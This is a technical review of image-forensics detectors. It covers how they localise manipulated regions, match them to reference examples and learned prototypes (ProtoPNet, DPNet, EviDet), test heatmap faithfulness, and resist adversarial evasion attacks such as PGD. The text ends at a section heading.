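# Detecting Manipulated Images and Adversarial Attacks by Matching Suspect Regions to Reference Examples

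## How these detectors work and who tries to fool them

Image forensics is the practice of determining whether a picture has been altered since a camera recorded it. Neural networks now do much of this work. Many return only a score, but some detectors also mark the part of the image that led to the verdict and show it beside a reference example (an image, patch or stored feature vector of known status), so that a person can judge the match. Researchers have applied the same idea to the related problem of detecting images altered to make a classifier err.

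*Fighting Fake News* (Huh, Liu and colleagues, 2018) discusses a photograph that looks authentic at first glance but contains an inserted car. The car and the scene come from photographs taken with different cameras, a Nikon and a Kodak, at different focal lengths and with different JPEG compression settings. Without access to either original, the detector samples up to 625 patches from the suspect picture, estimates for each pair whether the same camera and processing could have produced both, and merges the estimates into a map. The map marks the car because its patches are inconsistent with patches elsewhere in the picture.

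That design uses the rest of the picture as the reference, while other detectors use stored examples. In *Interpretable and Trustworthy Deepfake Detection via Dynamic Prototypes*, Trinh, Tsang and colleagues (2020) built DPNet, a detector for face videos that holds a small set of learned patterns, each tied to a patch from a real training video. When DPNet classifies a video as fake, it can show the training patch that the suspect part of the face resembles. For the car, a detector of this kind might mark the car's edge and show a training patch in which the fine grid left by JPEG compression breaks off in the same way. This display is persuasive, but we still need to check that the marked region produced the verdict and that the resemblance has to do with forgery, since both patches might simply show shiny red paint.

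### Forgeries and adversarial inputs

Image forgeries, which are meant to deceive people, take several forms. In a splice, the forger pastes pixels from one image into another. In a copy-move forgery, the pasted pixels come from the same image. Nandi and Natarajan (2026), in *Can Image Splicing and Copy-Move Forgery Be Detected by the Same Model?*, give the example of an act of violence duplicated within a picture of a peaceful crowd. Their detector marks both the copy and its source, because an examiner who sees only the copy may misread the scene. In inpainting, the forger fills a region with new content, often to remove an object. A face swap puts one person's face on another's head. In full synthesis, a generator produces every pixel, with no original photograph.

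Generative tools have made these distinctions less clear. *GDD* (2026), a dataset of manipulated satellite and aerial images, contains two kinds of forgery. Both start with a diffusion model (a generator that builds images by removing noise in stages) repainting a chosen region. One kind pastes the repainted region into the untouched original. The other keeps the model's whole output, so pixels outside the region have also passed through the generator, although the recorded mask covers only the region. In that case, a detector that compares a region with the rest of the image may have little untouched material to use.

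In *GIFTBench*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on a new collection of 115,013 manipulated images and found them much better at locating splices and copy-moves than removals and AI edits. Detectors mostly missed the altered area when they had not been trained on that type of manipulation, but they seldom flagged unaltered areas.

Adversarial inputs are meant to deceive a model. An adversarial perturbation changes many pixels by amounts too small to notice, while an adversarial patch is plainly visible and confined to one spot. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a standard classifier labelled it "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed a printed sticker beside the fruit, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence, though the sticker would not fool a person. A pasted picture of a real toaster was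 much less effective than the patch, which they had optimised to be more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

One image can belong to both groups, since a forger who expects a detector will try to fool both it and the public. In one case, a 17-year-old student invented a congressional candidate named Andrew Walz and gave him a synthetic portrait. A leading detector of the time rated the portrait 87% fake. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) added a perturbation invisible to viewers, and the detector then rated the portrait 99% real. Processing a forgery so that forensic tools accept it is called anti-forensics. Older anti-forensic methods, such as recompression and blurring, remove traces in general, whereas an adversarial perturbation targets a particular model.

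### From image to verdict

Most of these detectors share four steps, though not always in the same order.

The network first turns the image, or each patch of it, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar items get embeddings that lie close together, and the training determines what counts as similar. Huh and colleagues represent each patch by 4,096 numbers and train the network to predict whether two patches share camera and file properties, which pushes it to encode processing traces more than subject matter. An encoder trained to recognise objects favours subject matter instead, and Dou and colleagues point out that it may suppress the weak traces needed for forensics. Two patches of sky would then lie close together even if one of them was forged.

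Next the detector marks a region. A heatmap scores how strongly each area influenced the detector's output, whereas a localization mask labels the pixels the detector classifies as altered. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Active Adversarial Noise Suppression for Image Forgery Localization*, describe the usual procedure, which sets the mask to 1 at every pixel where a probability map $P$ exceeds a cut-off $\delta$ and to 0 everywhere else.

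The detector then compares the region's embedding with those of the references, usually by distance or angle, to get a similarity score. Finally, it compares that score, or a combination of scores, with a threshold. A single score can be enough. *ProtoShotXAI* (2021) reports that adversarial digits scored lower on average than clean ones in similarity to their predicted class, so a simple threshold worked as a detector, though it could flag a digit as adversarial without showing why.

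In the car example, marking and comparing are a single step because the map consists of comparisons. *Look Before You Judge* (2026) describes a method that picks out candidate regions, inspects each one, and then gives a verdict. When the underlying model judged one manipulated face by looking at the whole picture at once, it answered "authentic" and cited consistent skin tone. After inspection of the eyes, jawline and face boundary, the verdict changed to manipulated. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) adds a second map that estimates where the first map is reliable, because untouched photographs also contain areas with unusual statistics.

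The references come in five kinds:

- learned prototypes, embeddings that each stand for a typical patch of one class;
- training neighbours, the training images whose embeddings lie nearest to the suspect one;
- clean test images, onto which the detector pastes the suspect region to see whether it changes their labels too;
- the rest of the same image, or a collection of authentic photographs;
- retrieved cases, which a search fetches for a model that reads both images and text, the approach *VRAG-DFD* (2026) takes to face forgeries.

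Explanations also differ in how they relate to the verdict. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. The best-known example is Grad-CAM, which turns a network's gradients into a heatmap. The model's construction doesn't guarantee that such an explanation is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. A built-in explanation shows comparisons that the model makes while computing its verdict. DPNet calculates its verdict as a weighted sum of similarities to its prototypes, so the matches it displays contributed to the result.

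*Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) interprets its prototypes by gathering the images that attended most strongly to each one and looking for what those images had in common. The images for one prototype had distorted objects and unrealistic lines, and those for another had over-smooth surfaces. People supplied these descriptions afterwards, so a match may reflect something else that the images share.

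### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a detector scores three manipulated images 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean images 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags two of the three manipulated images and no clean ones, so the true positive rate is 67% and the false positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three manipulated images but also flags one clean image, which raises the rates to 100% and 33%.

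AUC summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random manipulated image scores above a random clean one. Here there are nine pairs of a manipulated and a clean image, and the manipulated image scores higher in eight of them, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score fakes as more authentic than real photographs.

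A detector can have a high AUC and still be unusable. When Guillaro and colleagues ran the 2018 car detector on a standard set of splices, its AUC was 0.976, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on manipulated images and its accuracy on clean ones) was 0.506 at the default threshold, about the same as random guessing. The scores ranked the images almost perfectly, but the default threshold was wrong for separating manipulated images from clean ones.

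False positives are a bigger problem when manipulated images are rare. If 100 of 10,000 uploads are manipulated, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% will flag 90 manipulated images and 495 clean ones, so about five in six flags will be wrong.

Masks are usually scored by F1, which is calculated from pixel counts. If 100 pixels are altered and the detector marks 80, of which 60 are right, it has 60 hits, 20 false alarms and 40 misses, and F1 is 2×60 / (2×60 + 20 + 40) = 0.67. In October 2026, Dou and colleagues reported that the best of four existing localizers, retrained on their images, averaged 0.60 over twelve outside datasets, with scores ranging from 0.20 to 0.92.

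### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Attackers most often want to get a manipulated image past the detector, which is called evasion. They may also want to make an authentic image look fake, for instance to discredit an inconvenient photograph. Carlini and Farid tried both against the same detector, changing only the lowest-order bit of a pixel's values. Altering 1% of the pixels was enough to pass off half of the fakes as real. They had to alter just under 7% to make half of the real images look fake, though the changes were still invisible to a viewer.

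When a detector explains its decisions, attackers can also target the explanation. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports an attack on a prototype network that classifies digits. After the attack, the prototype nearest to an image of a 2 was one for 0, but the network still labeled the image 2, so checking only the label would not have revealed the attack.

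Attacks also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. With only black-box access, the attacker must query the model, or attack a substitute and hope the result carries over. Carlini and Farid trained a smaller, less accurate network as a substitute and computed perturbations against it. The same images cut the target detector's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22, so keeping its weights secret gave little protection. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers an adversary who changes the model itself, either by retraining a finished prototype network until its prototypes are uninformative or by tampering with the training data to plant a backdoor.

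Researchers usually also limit the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm is the number of values changed. A patch attack limits the area instead and lets the pixels inside it take any value. These limits make experiments comparable, but real forgers don't have to obey them. Carlini and Farid note that against a detector with a 90% true positive rate, someone who keeps uploading different fake portraits will get one through after ten tries on average.

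The standard white-box attack under such a cap is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the common yardstick. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $y$ is the correct label. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the result back to the nearest image whose perturbation is in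 $S$. If a pixel starts at brightness 120 and may change by at most 8, three upward steps of 3 would take it to 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would seldom do much better. This evidence is experimental rather than a proof, and it concerns the loss the attacker chose to maximise.

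PGD is adaptable because the attacker chooses the loss. To erase a localization mask, the attacker measures the loss against the true mask. To falsify an explanation, the attacker rewards closeness to the wrong prototype. Peng and colleagues attacked four forgery localizers with PGD and five other methods. Under PGD noise of one to three brightness levels out of 255, a localizer called CoDE kept 3.5% of its normal F1 on average. They then added a network before CoDE to apply a counter-perturbation to the image, and performance recovered to 94.7%.

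*ForensicsSAM* (2025) instead uses a separate detector for adversarial noise, whose average accuracy stayed above 0.998 under four attacks. All four are existing attacks, and none targets the noise detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the whole design and optimises against all of it, would add the noise detector or the cleaning network to the loss.

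## Finding the region that drives the verdict

A detector has to select a suspect region before it can compare that region with reference examples. If it selects the wrong one, the comparison may be accurate but unrelated to why the image got its score. Detectors select regions in three main ways: tracing the score back through the network's gradients, changing parts of the image and rerunning the model, or using a network trained to outline altered areas.

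### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a gradient method for convolutional networks, and researchers still apply it to forgery detectors. Convolutional networks pass small filters over the image. Each filter, or channel, produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer, whose channels respond to complex patterns but still record position.

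Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$, for instance "fake", before its conversion to a probability. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a grid with $Z$ cells. The first formula gives each channel a weight:

$$w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Each gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly. Averaging over the grid leaves one number per channel. The second formula adds up the feature maps using these weights:

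$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only the areas that raise the score for the chosen class. Without it, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects.

Take a network with two channels and a grid of four cells:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

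Suppose the gradients for channel 1 are 0 and 0.4 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.2 in the bottom row, so its weight is 0.2. The gradients for channel 2 are all −0.1, so its weight is −0.1. The weighted sum is 0.7 and 0.2 in the top row and −0.3 and 0 in the bottom row. After ReLU, only the top row remains, and the top-left cell is the brightest.

That cell had a gradient of zero in channel 1, so a slight increase in channel 1 there would not have changed the score. Grad-CAM still highlights the cell because it averages the channel's gradients across the grid and applies that average to every cell. This does not happen in networks that average each channel over the whole grid just before a linear output layer, since all cells in a channel then have the same gradient. In other networks, Grad-CAM can highlight a place where changes barely affect the score.

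The map is also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14×14 cells, too few to trace the edge of a splice. But it is quick to compute, needing one forward pass and part of a backward pass. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the Grad-CAM maps looked much like maps made by covering parts of the picture in turn, and took a tiny fraction of the computation. SentiNet, a detector of adversarial patches, uses Grad-CAM to pick the region that it then pastes onto clean images.

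### Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods need no gradients. They alter part of the image, run the model again and attribute the change in score to the altered part. The simplest, occlusion, covers one square after another. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, worked with four more elaborate methods:

- LIME divides the image into superpixels (small groups of similar neighbouring pixels), replaces some of them with the image's mean colour, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, that predicts the score from which superpixels remain.
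- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory to divide the score among regions, so that their contributions add up to the total.
- RISE hides random parts of the image under many masks and averages the masks, weighted by the score each one produced. Areas that were visible when the score was high come out bright.
- SOBOL blurs regions to varying degrees and estimates how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for.

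These methods can all produce pictures unlike anything in the detector's training data, such as a face with a grey block over one eye. The score may then change because the picture is strange, not because the eye mattered. To avoid this, Tsigos and colleagues replaced regions with pieces of an almost identical image that the detector accepts as real. To make this image, they created two copies of the fake, one with random noise added and one with the same noise subtracted, and compared the detector's outputs. Repeating this with 40 noise samples gave an estimate of which pixel changes would make the image look more real to the detector. They changed the image in small steps in that direction until the detector accepted it as real or 80 rounds had passed.

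The evaluation used 1,270 images for each of four types of manipulation in FaceForensics++, a standard set of manipulated face videos. Each heatmap was judged by attacking only its highest-scoring superpixels and measuring how often the detector still recognised the fake. Accuracy should fall furthest when the heatmap has found the areas the detector depends on. On fakes with altered mouth movements, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 19.7% when ordinary LIME chose the top three superpixels to attack, and to 5.6% when the modified version chose them. Modified LIME did better on all four types of fake, but took 20.8 seconds per image instead of 4.4. RISE improved on two types and got worse on the other two.

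The evaluation may favour the modified methods, because the same attack algorithm produces the replacement image and tests the result. Tsigos and colleagues argue that the two uses do not overlap, since one attack covers the whole image and the other only a few superpixels. Both attacks still search for places where small adversarial changes sway the detector, which may not be where the forger left traces. The researchers compared the heatmaps with the manipulated areas only by eye, on four pairs of images.

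### Recovering a known attack region

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) measured that overlap directly for adversarial inputs. They divided 112 of their own photographs into regions by colour and attacked up to ten of the largest regions in each, one at a time. Each attack could change pixels only inside its region and had to make a standard object classifier label the picture "wolf spider". This gave them 608 adversarial images in which they knew which region caused the error.

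They used two measures of overlap. If $P$ is the set of pixels marked by the explanation, $C$ is the attacked region and $N$ is the number of pixels in the image, then

$$J = \frac{|P\cap C|}{|P\cup C|},\qquad H = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Ham}(P,C)}{N}$$

The Jaccard index $J$ is the number of pixels that are both marked and attacked, divided by the number that are either. The Hamming distance $\mathrm{Ham}(P,C)$ counts the pixels that are in only one of the two sets. Suppose the attacker changed 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and the explanation marks 120 pixels, 60 of them correctly. Then $J$ is 60/160, or 0.375, while $H$, the share of pixels on which the two sets match, is 0.99 because most of the image is background that was neither attacked nor marked. The Jaccard index is therefore far more informative for small regions.

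Göpfert and colleagues compared LIME, plain gradients and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. They ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 3 on explanations of equal size. On the Jaccard index, LIME had a mean rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and plain gradients 2.58. The ranks on the Hamming measure were nearly the same. All three methods found the attacked regions better than chance.

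The experiment's design somewhat favoured LIME, which marks whole superpixels, because the attacked regions were also connected areas of similar colour. The gradient methods rank pixels one by one. Mean ranks also don't measure how much of a region each method recovered. Some pixels outside the region may have contributed to the "wolf spider" verdict, so an explanation that marks them isn't necessarily wrong.

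### Networks trained to output a mask

The third approach is to train a network on forgeries with known masks to predict the probability that each pixel was manipulated, without examining the classifier's reasoning. Such a network can draw sharper outlines than Grad-CAM, but its accuracy depends on the forgeries in its training data.

Dou and colleagues measured this dependence by training five localizers on one source of forgery at a time and testing them on four. The table gives the F1 scores of SparseViT, which did best in 12 of the 16 pairings.

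| Trained on | Splices | Copy-moves | Removals | AI edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splices | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Copy-moves | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Removals | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| AI edits | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Localizers transfer unevenly between types of manipulation. After training on splices, the network did fairly well on AI edits, but after training on AI edits, its F1 on removals was 0.20. Among localizers already trained on older datasets, none scored above 0.31 on AI edits, and one version of SparseViT scored 0.23, compared with 0.64 on splices. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026) reports similar results on 231,000 images altered by four instruction-following editors. Existing localizers lost much of their accuracy on these images and adapted poorly from one editor to another.

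More varied training data improves localization. TruFor's average score on twelve outside datasets was 0.42 after training on an older collection and 0.56 after training on GIFTBench. Dou and colleagues also built a localizer, ForenScope, which averaged 0.67 on nine outside datasets, compared with 0.63 for SparseViT trained on the same data. An optional step that compares pixels with prototypes from the same image raised ForenScope's average to 0.69.

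The models also tended to miss particular parts of the altered region, which matters if the next step is to crop that region and match it. Models trained on removed content tended to miss the interior when the type of edit changed, while those trained on replaced content tended to miss the boundaries, where the most revealing traces of a splice may be.

### Heatmaps, attention maps and masks

Masks and heatmaps can look alike on screen, but a heatmap shows the pixels that influenced the detector's verdict, which may differ from the altered region that a mask marks. For the spliced car described earlier, a correct mask covers the whole car, while a correct heatmap might cover only its edge if the detector relied solely on the break in the JPEG grid.

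An attention map is made from the attention weights of a transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and repeatedly mixes information among them. The weights measure how much each patch contributed to the mixture, but not whether that information later raised the score, lowered it or had no effect.

A heatmap that extends beyond the ground-truth mask may still be right, because the mask shows the region an image editor was meant to alter, and the editor may also change pixels outside it. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) checked which pixels had changed in 368 edited photographs. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the mask was 34.5% for a GPT image editor and 1.14% for Flux, another generator. In 37 of the photographs, more of the change fell outside the mask than inside it.

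### Testing whether a heatmap is faithful

To test whether a heatmap is faithful, researchers usually delete the areas it marks, in order of importance, and compare the drop in score with the drop from deleting random areas. Overlap between the heatmap and a mask can't establish that the heatmap is faithful.

Kuturin and colleagues ran this test on a detector of AI-generated marketplace review photographs. They compared 17 maps with a random one on 200 locally edited photographs and 60 fully generated ones. Twelve maps beat the random map on the edited photographs, and eight did on the generated ones. Occlusion was among the best on both sets, while none of the Grad-CAM variants showed a clear advantage on either.

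The comparison also included a map that was just a blob in the centre of the picture, drawn without using the detector. Its average precision against the edit masks was 0.462, about level with the best heatmap at 0.466 and far above the random map at 0.170. Edited objects tend to sit near the middle of the frame, so a map can score well on overlap without containing any information about the detector. The blob failed the deletion test, which occlusion passed easily despite scoring only 0.256 on overlap with the masks.

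The result depends on the detector and on what replaces the deleted areas. No map beat the random one on an earlier version of the detector, which classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. On that version, switching the replacement from blur to a uniform mean value reversed the result for one family of methods. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this check on the final detector, whose results all use blur.

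Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, found a related pattern in deepfake detectors. The better a detector could separate real faces from a given generator's fakes, the more faithful its Grad-CAM maps were, with a correlation of 0.94. Heatmaps are thus least dependable on unfamiliar forgeries, where an examiner most needs them. The strong correlation also doesn't mean that the maps were accurate in absolute terms. Biswas used convolutional networks for this analysis, the type for which Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM, whereas Kuturin and colleagues used a transformer, which may explain part of the difference between their findings.

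### EviDet's test for evidence

*EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds the deletion test into a detector's training. It distinguishes artifacts, which are traces that may indicate manipulation, from evidence. A patch counts as evidence only if its score is used to compute the verdict and intervening on the patch changes the detector's "fake" response.

By this standard, many built-in heatmaps are incomplete. The detector in *SPECTRA-Net* (Arab, Achouri and Bouziane, 2026) scores 2,401 patches and displays the scores as a heatmap. But its classifier uses both patch information and features of the whole image, and the only evidence that the heatmap explains the verdict is a pair of example images.

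EviDet divides the image into a 32×32 grid. It shrinks and restores the image at three scales, records how fine detail changes, and combines this record with features from a pretrained vision model to give each patch $i$ an evidence score $e_i$ between 0 and 1. The classifier then receives a weighted average of the patch features $f_i$:

$$F = \frac{\sum_i (1+e_i)f_i}{\sum_i (1+e_i)}$$

This satisfies the first condition only moderately, because patches with no evidence still contribute to the verdict. They have weight 1, while patches with full evidence have weight 2.

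For the second condition, training includes two interventions. EviDet computes a soft mask $M_i = \sigma((e_i-\bar e)/\tau)$, where $\bar e$ is the mean evidence score, $\tau$ controls the sharpness of the mask, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\bar e = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.3$, a patch scoring 0.8 gets a mask value of 0.79 and a patch scoring 0.1 gets 0.27. The "keep" branch multiplies each patch's features by $M_i$, and the "drop" branch multiplies them by $1-M_i$. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the training penalty is

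$$-\log P_{\text{keep}} + \max\left(0,\; m-(P_{\text{original}}-P_{\text{drop}})\right)$$

where each $P$ is the probability of "fake". The first term is small when the marked patches are enough to sustain the verdict. The second is zero once removing them lowers the probability by at least $m$. If $m$ is 0.1 and removal lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, the penalty is 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues then compared several maps on the trained detector, with each map marking the same number of patches. A good map has a low value in the first column and a high value in the second.

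| Map | Fall in "fake" probability when only marked patches remain | Fall when marked patches are removed |
|---|---|---|
| EviDet's evidence map | 0.065 | 0.788 |
| Attention map | 0.074 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.263 | 0.176 |
| Random patches | 0.062 | 0.054 |

Random patches do well in the first column because traces of manipulation are spread widely enough that many different subsets of patches can support the verdict. The removal test distinguishes the maps much better. Among images that EviDet had classified as fake, 92.9% of the edited ones and 94.1% of the fully synthetic ones passed both tests when checked individually.

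The comparison favours EviDet's map, since the researchers trained the detector to respond to exactly these interventions and set the number of patches to suit that map. In a detector trained without the interventions, removing the map's top 20% of patches lowered the probability of "fake" by 0.404, while removing random patches had almost no effect, so the marked patches were necessary for the verdict. They were far from sufficient, though, because keeping only those patches lowered the probability by 0.553, whereas keeping a random 20% did not lower it.

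The interventions also raised accuracy in sorting images into real, edited and fully synthetic from 92.6% to 99.4%. On edited images, the evidence map reached an F1 of 0.75 against the true masks, which had loosely guided training. A faithful map can still come with an inaccurate description. In one failure, the map correctly centred on an altered stop sign, but the language model that writes EviDet's explanations described the edit as also covering the post and two pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues tested robustness to compression, blur, noise and resizing, which are much weaker challenges than an attacker who optimises against the evidence map.

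### Where people and detectors look

A faithful heatmap may still mark areas that mean little to a person. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 52 generated images to 100 participants and asked them to click on one or two points that looked artificial and explain why. They merged the clicks into a map for each image and compared it with heatmaps from 16 methods applied to four detectors, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they share no marked area.

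Agreement was highest for images without people. When a person was present, participants concentrated on the face and hands, which made their maps less similar to the detectors' maps. For clicks that participants explained by faulty texture or detail, the best average similarity from any combination of method and detector was 0.38. It was 0.29 for perspective and lighting and 0.22 for nonsensical writing. These are the best results from many combinations, so a typical heatmap would agree with people less.

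The marked regions varied considerably with the method. For the same detector, Grad-CAM and its variants produced similar maps, and LIME's were fairly close to them, but SHAP and occlusion marked quite different areas. Agreement among Grad-CAM variants is weak confirmation that a region drives the verdict, because the variants share most of their calculation.

Poletti and colleagues measured plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgment, and assumed that the papers introducing the 16 methods had already established their faithfulness. The deletion tests by Kuturin and colleagues suggest that faithfulness has to be checked for each detector. A low similarity score could mean either that the detector used cues people overlook or that the heatmap misrepresented what the detector used.

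## Matching image regions to learned prototypes

A heatmap shows which region influenced a verdict, but not what about that region counted as evidence. Prototype networks such as DPNet are meant to show this by matching patches to prototypes learned in training. The optional step that Dou and colleagues added to their localizer instead takes its prototypes from the suspect image.

### ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That* to identify bird species. A convolutional encoder turns a 224×224-pixel photograph into a 7×7 grid of embeddings. The next layer holds ten prototypes per species, each a vector of the same length as an embedding. For each prototype, this layer measures the distance to all 49 embeddings and converts the distances into a map of similarities.

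ProtoPNet keeps only the highest value in each similarity map, so a wing prototype counts equally wherever the wing appears. The final layer scores each species with a weighted sum of these values. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and its wing matched a wing prototype with 4.392, and both values contributed to the score for that species.

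This design reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders, and it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same encoder. With two of the six, it was more accurate.

### DPNet and a worked example

DPNet applies the same design to face videos. Its input is one colour frame and ten optical flow fields, which record how far and in what direction each pixel moves between frames. Together they cover about half a second, so a prototype can represent a flicker or a jerky movement. DPNet displays each prototype as a short clip. Trinh and colleagues gave the real and fake classes 50 prototypes each. They found prototypes for discolouration, facial jitter and unnatural head movement, among others.

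The similarity between a video clip and prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j = \max_{z}\frac{1}{1+\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2}$$

where $z$ ranges over the embeddings of the clip's patches. An identical patch gives a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance grows.

Take a simplified DPNet with one fake and one real prototype. Suppose the closest patch to the fake prototype is at a squared distance of 0.25 and the closest patch to the real prototype is at 1.0. The similarities are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5. Let each class's score give a weight of 1 to its own prototype and −0.5 to the other one, the weights with which ProtoPNet begins training. Then

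$$a_{\text{fake}} = 0.8-0.5\times0.5 = 0.55,\qquad a_{\text{real}} = 0.5-0.5\times0.8 = 0.10$$

and the softmax function converts these scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{fake}) = \frac{e^{0.55}}{e^{0.55}+e^{0.10}} \approx 0.61$$

The patches closest to the two prototypes may come from different parts of the face, because the network takes the maximum similarity separately for each prototype. For example, the mouth might be the closest match to the fake prototype while the forehead is the closest match to the real one.

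The probability also depends on how the network converts distance into similarity. ProtoPNet uses

$$\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The same distances then give similarities of about 1.61 and 0.69, and a fake probability of 0.80. The patches are as close as before, but the verdict looks much more confident.

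With 50 prototypes per class, the best match may also account for little of the score. If one fake prototype has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 49 average 0.2, the best match adds 0.8 to the fake score and the others add 9.8 in total. The top few matches are real inputs to the calculation, but a viewer who sees only those may not see the matches that determined the result.

### Training the prototypes

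The encoder and the prototypes learn together. DPNet's training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda_c R_{\text{clus}}+\lambda_s R_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_d R_{\text{div}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions and each $\lambda$ sets the strength of another term. The clustering and separation losses are

$$R_{\text{clus}}=\frac1N\sum_i \min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\min_z\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad R_{\text{sep}}=-\frac1N\sum_i \min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_z\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

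Here $N$ is the number of training clips, $y_i$ is the class of clip $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that class. The clustering loss is low when each clip has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss falls as each clip's patches move away from the other class's prototypes. If the clip in the example were a fake from the training set, it would add 0.25 to the first sum and −1.0 to the second.

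Trinh and colleagues give $\lambda_s$ as −0.2. Combined with the minus sign in the formula, this would pull the classes together, so one of the signs is probably a mistake.

Both losses come from ProtoPNet, and neither prevents several prototypes from learning the same pattern. DPNet therefore adds a diversity loss:

$$R_{\text{div}}=\sum_k\sum_{\substack{i\neq j\\ p_i,p_j\in P_k}}\max\left(0,\cos(p_i,p_j)-s_{\max}\right)$$

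The cosine is 1 for two prototypes that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. With $s_{\max}=0.3$, the value Trinh and colleagues chose, a pair with a cosine of 0.7 exceeds the limit by 0.4, while a pair with a cosine of 0.2 adds nothing to the loss. Without this loss, many of the prototypes responded to the test videos in nearly the same way, and AUC on FaceForensics++ fell from 99.2% to 97.8%.

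At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, which need not correspond to any real patch. Every few rounds of training, DPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training video of the same class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

This step, called projection, lets the detector show a real example. After projection, the prototype is the embedding of a single training patch, so the network compares the suspect clip with that patch rather than with an average of many.

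Projection changes the class scores, so it could also change the predicted class. Chen and colleagues proved that a correctly classified image keeps its predicted class if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two class scores are far enough apart. For ProtoPNet the required gap is $2m'\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, limits how far the prototypes may move. With ten prototypes per class and $\delta=0.1$, the gap must be at least 14.7, so the theorem applies only to confident predictions. It also assumes ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity, which DPNet doesn't use.

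After projection, ProtoPNet retrains its final layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero, so its predictions rely less on reasoning such as "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

### Limits of the displayed match

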